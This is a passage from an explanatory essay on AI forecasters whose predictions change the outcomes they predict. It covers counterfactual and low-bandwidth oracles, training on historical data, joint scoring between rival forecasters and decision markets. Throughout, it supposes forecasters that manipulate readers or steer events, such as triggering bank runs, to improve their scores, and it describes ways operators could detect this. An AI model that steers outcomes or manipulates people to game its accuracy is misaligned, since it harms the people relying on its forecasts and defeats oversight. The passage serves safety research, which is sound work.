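One way to remove the reward for influencing readers is to score a forecast only when nobody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle", an AI that chooses its answer as if nobody would read it. ("Oracle" here means an AI that only answers questions, not the source that settles a bet.) A separate device occasionally hides the answer, and the designers score the AI only on those occasions. Since the AI doesn't know in advance which answers the device will hide, it does best by giving the answer that would be right if nobody saw it.

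Suppose the charity appeal has a 30% chance of success when nobody publishes a forecast. The AI forecasts 30%, and publishing this raises the true chance to 32%. The forecast is slightly wrong, but the AI gains nothing by pushing the chance towards zero.

This design is particularly good for warnings. If an AI predicts that a flood will probably kill people and they leave in time, the forecast turns out to be wrong because the warning worked. A system scored on published forecasts would lose points for this. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about questions on future risks, where the best predictions are the ones that people prevent from coming true.

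However, if the device hides 1% of forecasts, a thousand forecasts provide only ten scores to learn from, and the device will occasionally hide a flood warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which forecasts are hidden only in the AI's internal model of the world. People would then receive every warning, but the forecasts would depend on that model being right about what happens when nobody sees them.

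An AI that assumes nobody will read its answer also gives little help to someone choosing between options. OldTek's board wants to know how the company would do with and without its chief executive, but the AI can only forecast what the board would do without advice and how that would turn out. And if several copies of the same AI advise different people, hiding one copy's answer doesn't remove the influence of the others.

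Even so, the operator could use the hidden forecasts to detect steering. If bank runs happen in 50% of the cases where the device hides a 90% forecast and in 82% of similar cases where people see it, the forecasts are causing runs. The operator could measure this effect without knowing whether the AI planned it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can send only a small amount of information. This limit would prevent an AI from manipulating people through a long, persuasive explanation. It wouldn't help in the bank example, where a single number is enough to start a run.

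### Training on the past

A forecaster trained only on old records can't change the outcomes in them, so training never rewards it for influencing outcomes. This is probably the easiest protection to implement, but it has at least three weaknesses.

Old records reflect the decisions people made at the time. Krueger and colleagues recount the case of a medical model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because earlier patients like them had done well. Those patients had done well because doctors treated them more aggressively, so using the model to decide who needed less care would have put patients with asthma in danger. Nothing rewarded the model for influencing doctors, but its forecasts were valid only if doctors ignored them.

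An AI forecaster may also behave differently once people start using it. Hudson points out that a capable system trained only on historical data might learn to pursue accuracy in general. After its release, it could then notice that its forecasts affect the outcomes it predicts, and its training data would not have shown it whether to use that influence.

The third weakness is that developers may train every version on past data but keep whichever does best with real users, which brings selection back, as it did for the company with forecasters in two cities. They could avoid this by scoring both versions on the same events. If the company publishes the 90% forecast, the true chance of a run is 82%. Publishing the forecast makes the event more predictable, but a rival scored on the same event benefits just as much. A rival that privately forecasts 82% has a loss of 0.148, compared with 0.154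 for the published forecast.

### Competing forecasters and learning markets

Hudson's joint scoring, which rewards forecasters only for beating each other, applies the same principle to conditional forecasts. In the experiments, networks trained without it at first became more accurate about all eight options. Later, their forecasts for the chosen option kept improving, but their overall accuracy became much worse and the decisions stopped improving. Only forecasts for the chosen option can be compared with results, so a company relying on that comparison would have seen steady progress.

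Joint scoring also removed steering that a network had already learned. It did so faster, and led to better decisions, than training that ignored the forecasts' influence, which Hudson compares to using only historical data. This advantage appeared when the two competing forecasts differed slightly, but the two methods performed about the same when the forecasts were identical.

The options have to be specific for this to work. Hudson imagines a professor who asks an AI how much they would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant. If the AI predicts a disappointing meal, the professor may order something cheap and be disappointed. The forecast can influence the choice of dish because the question didn't specify one. A government that asked about "a bank rescue" without specifying its size would have the same problem. Hudson proves that forecasters can help search even a very long list of detailed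 options with few comparisons, although the proof again assumes that they all know the same things.

Chan takes another approach and describes a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in a model that allows for audits.

Decision markets can be used to train forecasters that hold different information. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) reports simulations in which each learner has its own piece of evidence and earns money by improving the market's forecasts. In a contextual bandit problem, a learner sees some evidence, picks an action and finds out only how that action turned out. The learners start without knowing what their evidence means, so they have to discover both how to interpret it and whether honesty is profitable. Together they learned to perform as well as a single system trained on all the evidence.

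When the market sometimes chose options at random, the learners' forecasts became highly accurate, but the random choices made the decisions worse. Wang and Pfeiffer later avoided this problem with proxy forecasts, which predict the decision maker's own evidence. Each learner saw the previous learner's report before making its own, so the last report could combine everyone's evidence.

In the 2022 simulations, the learners often learned to report accurately, but what they learned depended on their starting values. A rule that makes honesty the best strategy therefore doesn't guarantee that a learner will learn to be honest. An organisation that trained AI forecasters this way would need to repeat the training from many starting points and test the resulting forecasters on decisions where it already knew the right answer.
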